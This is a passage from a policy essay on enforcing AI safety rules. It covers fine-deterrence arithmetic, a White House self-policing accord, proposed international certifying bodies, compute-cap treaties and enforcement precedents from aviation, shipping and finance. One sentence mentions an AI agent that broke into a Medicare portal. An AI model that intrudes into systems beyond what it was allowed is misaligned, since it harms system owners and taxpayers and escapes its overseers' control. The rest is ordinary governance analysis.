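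If a developer publishes an uncertified model under its own name, the violation is easy to detect, so the chance of punishment is high. But a daily fine makes little sense, because the developer can't undo the release. The law should instead impose a large penalty for publishing and require a check before release that the developer can't skip by accident. These measures still won't deter an anonymous developer or one in a country that refuses to help. The same problem arises if someone steals a licensed model and publishes it, so a licence should include strict security requirements.

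### What a fine has to cost

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule.

The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion of turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, that deters violations worth less than $750 million to the company. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At the same chance of detection, the $3 million fine deters violations worth less than $1.5 million.

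The table applies the same calculation to other penalties, assuming a single violation that lasts a year.

| Penalty | Most that the $50 billion company could pay | Largest gain it deters at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, operating without a disclosure statement ($1,000 a day) | $365,000 | About $183,000 |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation ($1 million a day) | $365 million | About $183 million |
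| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order ($10 million a day) | $3.65 billion | About $1.8 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order ($20 million a day) | $7.3 billion | $3.65 billion |

The rule in the top row is less strict than it looks. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. But a company with at least $500 million of revenue could ignore the rule for a year at a cost of less than 0.1% of that revenue. Most companies will comply anyway, because filing a form is cheap and breaking the law is embarrassing. They would be much more tempted to ignore a demanding safety standard.

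Suppose a firm with $50 billion in turnover and $50 billion in assets refuses a $1 billion safety measure that would save it $0.4 billion in expected damages. Refusing gains the firm $0.6 billion. The EU's maximum fine is just large enough to deter it if there is a 50% chance of detection. If adopting the measure would also shift $1.5 billion of profit to a rival, refusing would gain the firm $2.1 billion, and the maximum fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

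Like a tax, a fine can take money from a firm before any accident, but appeals can delay it for years. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and Google lost its final appeal in September 2024. An AI company that expected seven years of appeals might focus mainly on the market it could win in the meantime.

Stopping sales of a product often deters a firm more than a fine does. Under ordinary liability, the firm in the certification example gains $50 million by staying uncertified. An EU-style fine of 3% of its $900 million in sales would be $27 million, too little to deter it even if detection were certain. If a regulator that caught the firm instead ended its sales halfway through, the firm would lose $425 million, half of what it would have earned, and a 12% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. The example assumed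 that nobody could sell an uncertified system, but a ban that missed most violators would also deter the firm.

A government that can stop sales also needs a penalty for companies that keep selling. A company with a turnover of $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day. If a suspended model brought in a fifth of that and half of the income was profit, the company would make almost $14 million a day by defying the order. It could pay the FRONTIER Act's $10 million penalty and still come out ahead. The bill therefore also allows up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully break an emergency order, a penalty that executives cannot pass on to shareholders as they can a fine. It would also require a court to order compliance once the government had shown a violation.

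### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI took a different approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it has no legal force.

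In the deterrence condition, the fine for leaving the accord is zero, so a company has only its conscience and reputation as reasons to keep its promises. These have some effect. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. But the company plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, while asking Congress to require 60 to 90. That makes sense for a company in a race, since a legal requirement would delay its American rivals too. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, as InfoCom reports, that one company breaking its word would be enough to endanger the public.

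State law could make some of these promises enforceable. From 2028, Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If a company copied its commitments under the accord into that framework, the state could fine it up to $1 million the first time it broke them and up to $3 million after that. A company could avoid these fines by leaving the commitments out, unless the state required it to include them.

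## What an international certifying body would do

A national licence applies only in the country that issues it, but the harm from an AI system often crosses borders. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and Australian taxpayers paid for much of the response. Australia can set conditions for companies that want to operate there, but it has little power over a developer that has no Australian customers and whose agent reaches an Australian server.

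A government may also gain by not regulating its own developers. The firm in the certification example has no liability. Its system earns $900 million and does $250 million of harm if uncertified, or earns $800 million and does $80 million of harm if certified. Suppose all the firm's shareholders live in one country, where 10% of the harm falls. That country gains $875 million from the uncertified system and $792 million from the certified one, so a government that ignores harm abroad has a reason not to require the certificate, even though the world as a whole would be $70 million better off with it. The government would want the certificate only if more than about 59% of the harm fell on its own people.

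If the government required the certificate, the firm could earn $100 million more in a country that didn't, and it would move if moving cost less than that. It might not need to move its headquarters, since developers can rent computing power abroad. Trager and colleagues warn that governments could compete to weaken their rules.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies could do. Four concern the technology: supporting safety research, building agreement about the risks, developing advanced AI, and giving more countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, checking compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

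Certification and licensing are part of checking compliance, which can be more or less intrusive. Countries can report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body can also audit their laws or send inspectors into data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the checks become more intrusive.

### A body that inspects developers

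One of the earliest clear proposals, *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chidambaram, 2017), would have every AI laboratory and company register with a new United Nations body and disclose its facilities, researchers and aims. A laboratory whose new method surpassed human intelligence would report it to the body, and could announce it or publish the code only after the body's experts approved. If attempts to control a superintelligence failed, the body would ban further attempts until it had approved a solution.

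This amounts to a worldwide licence, but it would apply far too broadly. It covers methods that beat people at a single narrow task, so a better chess program might need United Nations approval. Chidambaram also admires the Swiss government, where he says all seven members must sign top-level decisions. If the new body copied that rule, any one member could block the release of a safe system or a ban on a dangerous one.

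Chidambaram recognises that any single nation can override the UN's rules. In the long term, he proposes making the UN at least as rich as the richest country, partly by taxing companies that replace workers with AI. No government seems likely to agree to that. His more practical suggestion is to begin with registration and non-binding rules.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would start as an informal forum issuing recommendations, guidelines and standards. It would not certify or ban anything. They reasoned that binding rules suit problems that countries already understand and agree on, while looser arrangements are quicker to set up and easier to change. They expected strong oversight and enforcement to become necessary eventually, because countries would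 have much to gain by cheating.

Proponents of an international forum wanted it to start before countries adopted conflicting policies that would be politically difficult to undo. That opportunity has largely passed, since the European Union, China and several American states now have quite different AI laws. A forum could still bring the laws closer together, but it would have to persuade governments to change rules they have already defended at home.

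OpenAI proposed a much stronger body on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman testified to the Senate. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems. Companies might adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

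The agency would concentrate on threats to human survival and let each country decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. This narrow scope is sensible, because governments that disagree about censorship may still agree about engineered viruses. But the proposal gives no figure for the threshold and does not explain who would punish a developer that ignored the agency.

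The IAEA is also an imperfect model for an AI agency. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to accept the same inspections, though they have volunteered some facilities. An AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI most closely, and those leaders include two of the five states, the United States and China.

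A milder arrangement would leave uncertified systems legal but make their developers strictly liable, as Scherer proposed for one country. One World Trust's *The Pressing Need for Effective, Timely and Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions that Patrick Sharkey has explored whether this could work internationally. An international version would need courts in many countries to apply similar rules and enforce one another's judgments. Like the national version, it would be weak against developers with few assets.

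### A body that certifies states

The International AI Organization (IAIO) that Trager and colleagues propose would use jurisdictional certification, which means examining and certifying a country's regulatory system. It would never need to certify a company.

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum standards, with advice from companies and researchers. They start with threats to public safety, where countries' interests are most alike, so Chile can keep its own approach to privacy.
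2. Chile puts the standards into law, for example by licensing large models, their developers and big data centres, and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The IAIO audits Chile. It checks that the law matches the standards and that the regulator can reliably enforce it. It would probably also check results, as the international body against money laundering does when it scores countries on 11 outcomes.
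4. If Chile passes, it gets a certificate. The IAIO continues to check, because a good law is worth little if the regulator later loses its staff or its nerve.
5. If Chile stops enforcing the law, it loses the certificate. Other members then refuse products that rely on its AI, and may stop selling it advanced chips.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme by agreeing on standards and a way to certify one another. One standard would require members to refuse AI products from uncertified countries, so countries that stayed outside would lose another market each time a member joined.

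The first of three main reasons to certify states instead of companies is secrecy. An examiner who checks a frontier model thoroughly may learn how the developer trained it, and governments would not want an international official to take that knowledge to a rival. Under the IAIO, only the home regulator has to enter the laboratory.

The second reason is speed. A national regulator can order a halt under its own law, as the United States did in June 2026, while an IAEA-style agency would refer a violation to the UN Security Council. After an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, the IAEA's board took until February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. The first UN sanctions followed that December, more than four years after the sites were revealed, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

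The third reason is that countries keep their sovereignty. Each can choose how to meet the standards, and the IAIO needs no power over companies. Trager and colleagues think countries could even create the IAIO without a treaty, since members would enforce its certificates through their own trade laws.

The weakness is that the IAIO learns about a developer only through its home government. Like a private verifier with a single client, a regulator responsible for one national champion may be reluctant to fail a company that employs thousands of voters and supplies the army. The IAIO could catch some of the failures that a regulator overlooks by testing models through the developer's public service, which would reveal no trade secrets. These tests would show whether a model helped with dangerous requests, but not how the developer was using more powerful models internally.

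If a country can only hold or lose its certificate, auditors might overlook a moderate failure because losing the certificate would hurt the country's whole economy. Two or three grades would help, with a warning before any loss of trade. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already keeps separate "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls.

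### Who would run it

Trager and colleagues list three ways to give powerful countries more influence, but do not propose a fixed division of votes. Votes could be weighted by something like the size of a country's economy, powerful countries could hold permanent seats on the board, or the body could decide by consensus. Consensus tends to favour the powerful in practice, though it sounds the most equal of the three.

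Leading states won't join a certifying body they can't influence, and other states won't trust one that the leaders control. The International Monetary Fund uses weighted votes, and the United States holds about 16.5% of them. The biggest decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. An International AI Organization (IAIO) with similar rules could probably never revoke the American certificate.

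The IAEA's board reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Countries would gain or lose these seats as they advanced or fell behind. Technical experts, civil society groups and countries without leading developers would also have seats.

The choice of measure would decide who got those seats. Britain ranked second to the United States in the number of significant AI systems released in 2022, with eight, and China ranked third, with three. China ranked second in private investment that year, with $13.4 billion, and Britain third, with $4.4 billion. South Korea ranked sixth in investment but did not appear in the ranking by number of systems.

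An international certifying body would be wise to separate setting standards from awarding certificates. Governments have a good claim to vote on the standards, because they will have to put them into law. But a country that votes on its own certificate, or on a rival's, has a reason to ignore the audit. Professional auditors could award the certificates under published criteria, with appeals going to a panel that excluded the country under review and its rivals.

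The IAIO's legal form is also undecided. A UN agency would have the broadest legitimacy, but the five permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. The alternatives are an independent non-profit, like ICANN, which manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and private groups, like the vaccine alliance Gavi. Either could probably act faster, but would have to work harder to convince countries that it was fair.

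### Treaties that forbid the largest systems

Proposals for a certifying body assume that some powerful systems will pass. Several recent proposals would instead forbid systems above a limit, at least until people know how to make them safe.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing used to train an AI system and on the computing used to run it. The second cap would limit how fast a system could operate. Laws would set both caps, and security features in AI chips would help enforce them. For the most dangerous systems below the caps, developers would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and control before building them, a requirement close to a licence. Aguirre would begin with national rules and seek international agreements later.

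*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an example treaty, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeded the limit. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to verify.

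The coalition would need the research ban, extreme as it looks, because a cap on computing would soon fail without it. If the computing needed for a given system falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier threshold example, a system that needs 100 times the permitted amount today will fit under the cap in just over four years. The coalition would have to keep lowering the cap or stop the improvements. Both would be hard, especially policing research, because a new training method may start as a few lines of mathematics.

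A cap has a large advantage over certification because nobody has to judge whether a system is safe, but it forbids safe systems along with dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 models above the cap would each cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, and examiners catch 90% of the dangerous models without failing any safe ones. One dangerous model gets through, so certification does better than the cap only if the 90 safe models are worth more than about $56 billion each. If the examiners catch 99%, that figure falls to about $5.6 billion.

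MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from a much more pessimistic estimate, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If 60 of the 100 models were dangerous and examiners still caught 90% of them, six would get through, and each safe model would have to be worth $750 billion to justify certification. Supporters of certificates and supporters of a ban therefore disagree mostly about how many systems would be dangerous and how reliably anyone could identify them. On these figures, there is little reason to ban today's chatbots but strong reason to ban a system that is probably lethal and that no test can reliably assess.

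OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Aguirre replies in effect that a government needs to watch only the specialised chips, which a handful of companies make. He is probably right about training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but OpenAI's objection gets stronger as that number falls.

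Critics also ask how such a halt would end. The treaty would create a governing body that could change the rules, but that body would need some way to recognise a safe system before lifting the ban. A prohibition would only postpone this problem, though several more years of research might make it easier.

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if it took effect today, but say that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

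### The day an uncertified model appears

If a company puts a powerful new model online without telling any regulator, the consequences depend on how the licensing or certification system is designed and where the company is.

| Design | What it certifies or permits | Who inspects the developer | What happens on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith's forum | Nothing | Nobody, unless national law provides for it | The forum can discuss the case and issue advice |
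| Chidambaram's UN body | New methods that surpass human intelligence | The UN body | It can open an inquiry, but needs governments to stop the model |
| OpenAI's agency | Projects above a threshold | International inspectors | It can order restrictions, but needs the host country to admit inspectors and enforce them |
| IAIO | Countries' regulatory systems | The national regulator | A certified country's regulator can stop the developer; members can refuse imports from an uncertified country |
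| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training runs below a limit | The coalition, mainly by tracking chips | If the model is above the limit, the coalition has already failed to catch the training run |

The IAIO works best if the company is in a certified country. The home regulator can already halt the model without the IAIO's permission. The IAIO later asks whether the regulator acted and why it had not noticed the training run. One missed model would hardly justify withdrawing the country's certificate, but a government that knew about the model and did nothing would deserve to lose it.

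The IAIO cannot act directly against a developer in an uncertified country. Member countries can forbid their own companies to buy the developer's model or build it into products, and the developer would then lose most of its reputable customers. But people in certified countries could still use the model through the developer's website, and if the developer had published the model's files, copies would be on thousands of computers within days. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

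The treaty would do more than the other designs to prevent the events of that Monday, because it tries to stop the training. But if they happened anyway, it would leave the fewest good options. A coalition member could shut the model down and prosecute the company. The coalition could withhold chips from a country outside it, impose sanctions or threaten force, but none of these would recover a model that people had already copied.

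All the designs would work better against a developer that wants to sell to large businesses than against one that wants to cause harm or make a political point.

### Secrets

Governments fear that an international inspection could expose their companies' methods to competitors or hostile states. Trager and colleagues take this risk seriously and cite scholars who believe that some countries used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Keeping foreign inspectors out of the laboratory removes much of the danger, but the standards themselves can still reveal sensitive information.

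If one laboratory found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss models as capable as those that used to need 10²⁷, so the IAIO should cut the threshold to 10²⁵. But every rival would learn from a sudden cut that such a discovery was possible, and the laboratory's home government might prefer to keep it secret.

The IAEA offers a partial solution. After discovering secret nuclear sites in Iraq following the 1991 Gulf War, it began to accept intelligence from governments. It restricted the material to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. A government could similarly brief the head of the IAIO in private, or recommend a new threshold without explaining it. But other members might suspect that an unexplained threshold was meant to hold back their companies.

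Some standards don't require such secrets. An examiner can test whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how the developer trained it. Officials can also estimate how efficient training has become by comparing models' test scores with the computing power used to train them. For standards that do require secrets, a smaller group of allies could share more information and apply stricter rules among themselves, while the IAIO maintained a minimum for everyone.

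### Standards that arrive late

Agreeing on an international standard often takes about three years. If the computing needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in that time, so a compute threshold would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the standard-setting body work with faster groups of experts, and that a few leading or like-minded countries deal with urgent risks first. But countries left out of the early talks may later refuse to adopt rules they had no part in writing. A reasonable compromise, as with national standards, would be for members to agree on lasting goals and let technical staff update the tests and thresholds every few months. Each change would take effect unless members overruled it.

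National regulators would still have to apply each update. The IAIO's quick updates would be of little use if changing a number required an act of parliament, so auditors should check that a country's regulator can adopt new tests on its own authority.

### Countries that cannot afford a regulator

Most countries have no frontier developer and few people who could examine one. If certification required each of them to build an expert agency, the scheme would exclude poor countries from trade because they could not afford one.

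Trager and colleagues propose letting a country ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. The IAIO would do the technical work, and the country would impose any penalties. Suppose a competent agency costs $50 million a year, and 40 small countries have one significant developer each. Separate agencies would cost $2 billion a year. If a shared team could do the work for $400 million, each country would pay $10 million. The IAIO would then be auditing countries that relied on its own inspectors, so a different team should do the audits.

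The import rule may be less severe for poor countries than it sounds, because it depends on where the AI came from. A clothing maker in an uncertified country should still be able to export if it used a model from a certified country. But it would have to prove where the model came from, which is much easier for a large exporter than for a small one. Export controls could hurt more, because they might stop a poor country from buying chips or advanced models.

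Ho and colleagues discuss a separate organisation that would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that the market serves badly. Access could be a reward for joining the safety scheme, which seems fairer than relying only on the threat of exclusion. But a model powerful enough to be a valuable reward may also be dangerous to spread. Many countries also lack the electricity, training and internet connections to benefit from it, and may gain more from help with those than from a free model.

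### The military gap

The IAIO would not cover AI built under a government's direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. This is a large omission, since armed forces control most of the world's deadliest weapons and may take greater risks than companies do when they fear falling behind.

Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the federal government invested roughly $3 billion. Second, many governments were already writing civilian rules, which provided a starting point. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for it would delay rules for the systems most likely to be the first to cause harm.

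Ho and colleagues explain that a military agreement would be harder because each side would worry that the other was secretly cheating, but mutual inspections could expose its own secrets. Countries agreed on inspections for chemical weapons after difficult negotiations, but the biological weapons treaty still has no comparable system.

Civilian rules would have some effect on armies, because armies buy a lot of civilian technology. A model built for ordinary customers would still need a licence if the army later used it. But a government could move a project that had failed its examination into the defence ministry, where the IAIO would have no authority. To limit this, the standards could require any model to pass the civilian examination before people outside the government used it. That would protect customers, but it would not prevent an accident inside a military laboratory.

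A treaty against superintelligence could hardly exempt militaries the way the IAIO would. If MIRI is right that such a system would probably be catastrophic whoever built it, exempting even one army would be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty would therefore have to solve the verification problem that the IAIO avoids.

### The bodies that exist today

Several international bodies already work on AI, but none of the global ones can certify a country's AI regulation or ban a model.

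| Body | What it does | Can it certify? | Can it ban a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Publishes principles and collects voluntary reports from developers | No | No |
| ISO and IEC, which write industrial standards | Publish AI standards, including one for how an organisation manages AI | No; separate firms issue certificates against the standards | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence about AI's risks and benefits | No | No |
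| International network of AI safety institutes | Develops and compares tests | No | No |
| European Commission | Enforces the AI Act | Not frontier models | Yes, within the EU |

Ho and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found early work on principles and standards but little oversight or certification. The main control on inputs came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which restricted sales to China of some advanced chips or the machines that make them. The three governments coordinated these restrictions but imposed them through national laws, and no international body issued the permits.

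Trager and colleagues hoped the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England would start the process, and they wanted governments to settle the structure of a new organisation within six months. The summit produced a joint declaration on AI risks and led to more meetings, but it did not lead to an IAIO.

The European Commission comes closest to the body these proposals describe. It can order a developer to withdraw a frontier model from 27 countries because their governments agreed by treaty that EU law would bind companies in their territory.

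## Why an international body needs national governments

The European Commission can ban an AI model and fine a company, but if the company refuses to pay, the courts and officials of a member state have to collect the money. Most international bodies get even less help. In 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. He later visited several countries whose governments had promised to carry out the court's warrants, including South Africa in 2015, and none of them arrested him.

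An international AI body could ban a model, but like other international bodies, it would have no police, courts or customs officers to enforce the ban. It would need national governments to seize computers, fine the company, block a website or turn goods away at a port. The ban's effect would therefore depend on how willing governments were to enforce it. Other industries have decades of experience of when governments enforce international decisions.

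### Who finds the breach and who acts

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO, their proposed body for certifying states, on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. OpenAI modelled its proposal on nuclear inspections. Forestry, however, has a private scheme that seems to work without governments.

| Field | Who finds the breach | Who acts | What the violator loses |
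|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | UN auditors and national regulators | Countries the airlines fly to | Routes |
| Shipping | Port inspectors and UN auditors | Countries the ships visit | Time in port, or entry |
| Finance | Assessors from other governments | Governments and banks | Easy access to banks and investors |
| Nuclear power | UN inspectors | Members of the UN Security Council | Trade, if the members agree on sanctions |
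| Forestry | Private auditors | The owner of the label, and buyers | The label and any higher price it brings |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't close a route. The American regulator, the FAA, judges for itself whether a country meets ICAO's standards, and can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The EU and China have related policies. A government can also act without waiting for ICAO. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh four days after a Russian airliner flying from there crashed.

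Thailand felt the effect of these refusals. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in its aviation regulator, and by March Japan and South Korea had stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. The FAA also downgraded Thailand in December 2015, but it did not restore Thailand's full status until April 2025. Thai Airways had given up its last American route shortly before the downgrade, so Thailand had little to lose in the United States and less reason to hurry. The FAA may also have been harder to satisfy, but the difference is what one would expect if refusals have more effect when they stop more trade.

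Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year Trager and colleagues give for ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. These figures are strong evidence that flying became safer, but they do little to show that ICAO's audits were responsible. Aircraft, radar and pilot training all improved over those 75 years, and ICAO only began auditing every member in 1999.

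Shipowners can register their ships in countries that barely enforce the rules, a problem much like that of AI developers moving abroad. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes the rules and audits governments, but it has no enforcement powers. Port inspectors enforce the rules by boarding foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones, wherever they are registered. European and Canadian ports together inspect roughly 17,000 ships a year and detain about 4% of them. The main treaty on pollution from ships requires ports to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than others, so a country can't help its shipowners by staying out of the treaty.

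A country with important ports can also change the rules for everyone. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required double hulls on tankers visiting American ports, and the IMO adopted a similar rule in 1992. Large spills from tankers fell from an average of 24.5 a year in the 1970s to 1.8 in the 2010s, according to the tanker owners' pollution federation. Double hulls can explain only part of the decline, since the average had already fallen to 9.4 in the 1980s.

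The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can't freeze a bank account, but governments and banks treat business from countries on its money-laundering lists as riskier. Banks do this partly because their own regulators may punish them for carelessness. Pakistan was on the FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 reforms to get off it. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

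Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The recommendations mostly concern laws and institutions, so the figures describe what governments have put in place, not how much money laundering has fallen. Any fall is very hard to measure because criminals hide their laundering.

The nuclear inspection system has the best inspectors of the four, but its response to violations is the least reliable. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003. The council adopted its first major sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

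Part of the difference is that nuclear cases are harder, since a government will give up a great deal of trade for a bomb. But the procedure matters too. Japan could refuse Thai flights on its own, while Security Council sanctions need nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Two of those members are the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, so an AI body that referred violations to the council would probably never get a decision against either country's companies.

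### Whether private schemes can manage without states

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) looks like an international body that doesn't need national governments. It sets standards for forest management, and more than 40 private and public bodies audit forests and companies against them. A separate organisation accredits the auditors. Auditors also check every company that handles the wood, because certified wood looks the same as ordinary wood. Buyers will often pay more for certified wood, so the scheme can reward good forestry even where the government does nothing to protect forests.

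A landowner who wants to clear a forest doesn't apply for Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification. FSC certificates cover about 160 million hectares, roughly 4% of the world's forest. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation in Mexico. The FSC label is valuable only because courts will stop others from copying it.

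The low coverage would matter more for AI than for forestry. A well-managed forest does some good even if the forests around it are cut down, but many careful developers can't make up for one that releases a model able to help someone make a virus.

Private schemes do better when companies can't easily refuse. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require shops around the world to meet a common security standard, and a shop that ignores it may lose the ability to take cards, which most shops can't do without. Nvidia has comparable power over AI developers. It could refuse to sell chips to uncertified developers, and no government would need to act.

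Nvidia would lose sales by refusing, though, and a rival might make them instead. If all the chip makers agreed to refuse, they could be breaking competition law. Companies with this kind of power have usually used it against a whole country only when a government forced them to. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between the world's banks, cut off Iranian banks in March 2012 because a new EU law required it.

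### Making trade depend on a certificate

Under conditional market access, an approach drawn from aviation and shipping, each IAIO member country would pass a law forbidding the import or sale of relevant AI products unless every country in their supply chain was certified. The ban would cover a chatbot trained in an uncertified country and could cover a car whose braking system came from one. Members could also refuse to export AI chips and advanced models to uncertified countries.

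Governments already coordinate export bans on missile technology and on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They tell one another which sales they have refused, and agree not to make those sales themselves. Some of the goods, such as certain chemicals, have many civilian uses, so controlling general-purpose goods like AI chips is not a new problem.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a good precedent for combining the two bans. Its members stopped buying the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them. Every country in the UN eventually joined, and production of these chemicals has fallen by about 99%. The trade bans were only one reason, since rich countries also paid poor ones to switch and chemical companies found affordable substitutes.

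The protocol also shows where an import ban becomes difficult. Members banned imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. In 1993 they decided this second ban wasn't feasible. A ban on shirts designed with AI would have the same problem, because no test of a shirt can show which model the designer used. An AI rule would work better if it covered AI services and goods that contain a model, but not goods merely designed or made with AI.

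### When a country would join

Suppose a country gains 10, in any unit of money, by keeping its AI rules lax, because its developers avoid the cost of safety work. Its foreign AI sales are worth 40. If it has no certificate, it loses the part of those sales that would go to certified countries. It will join if

certified countries' share of its foreign market × foreign sales > gain from lax rules.

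| Foreign sales | Certified countries' share | Loss from staying out | Gain from lax rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 8 | 10 | Stays out |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 | Joins |
| 12 | 80% | 9.6 | 10 | Stays out |

The first country joins once the certified countries hold more than 25% of its foreign market. The country with sales of only 12 would stay out until they held more than 83%. An export ban on advanced chips might persuade it to join sooner. If the ban cost it another 2, staying out at 80% would cost 11.6, and it would join. A country with no AI sales abroad and no use for foreign chips would lose nothing by staying out, which is roughly why trade pressure has had so little effect on North Korea.

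One country's decision to join can lead another to join. Suppose the founders hold 20% of the world market, and two countries outside, with foreign sales of 60 and 40, each gain 10 from lax rules. The first would lose 12 (20% of 60) by staying out, so it joins. The second would lose only 8, so it stays out at first. If the first country buys 10% of the world's AI, the certified share rises to 30%. The second would then lose 12 by staying out, so it joins too. Departures can spread in the same way. If certified countries held 50% of the market and a member with 30% left, the share would fall to 20%, and the country with sales of 40 would have reason to leave too.

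The example assumes that members refuse uncertified products, but each would be tempted to accept them. Suppose there are ten members, each with 5% of the market, and refusing the outsider's products costs each member 0.5 because its businesses lose a cheap supplier. If all ten refuse, the outsider loses 20, but if six quietly let the products in, it loses only 8 and has no reason to join. Each of the six saves 0.5 and can hope that the others will keep refusing.

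To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade ban a condition of certification, so that a member that let the products in would lose its own certificate. If its foreign sales were also worth 40, it would lose access to the other nine members, worth 18, to save 0.5. Punishment would then be the default, whereas international enforcement usually requires a government to find the political will to punish. Trager and colleagues say similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

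The stronger clause also makes the scheme harder to start, because the founding members must change their trade laws rather than just promise to consider it. And it makes the departure of a large member more dangerous. Trager and colleagues warn that if one key country left, the scheme could return to the weaker, voluntary version or end.

A bigger problem is that refusing the leaders' products would cost a member far more than 0.5. If its hospitals, banks and offices all ran on American models, refusing them might cost it 30, and the threat of losing 18 would not be enough to make it refuse. Conditional market access could therefore work well against a medium-sized country with exports to protect, but it probably couldn't force the United States to accept rules it disliked, so at least one of the leaders would have to want the scheme.

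### Which treaties achieve their aims

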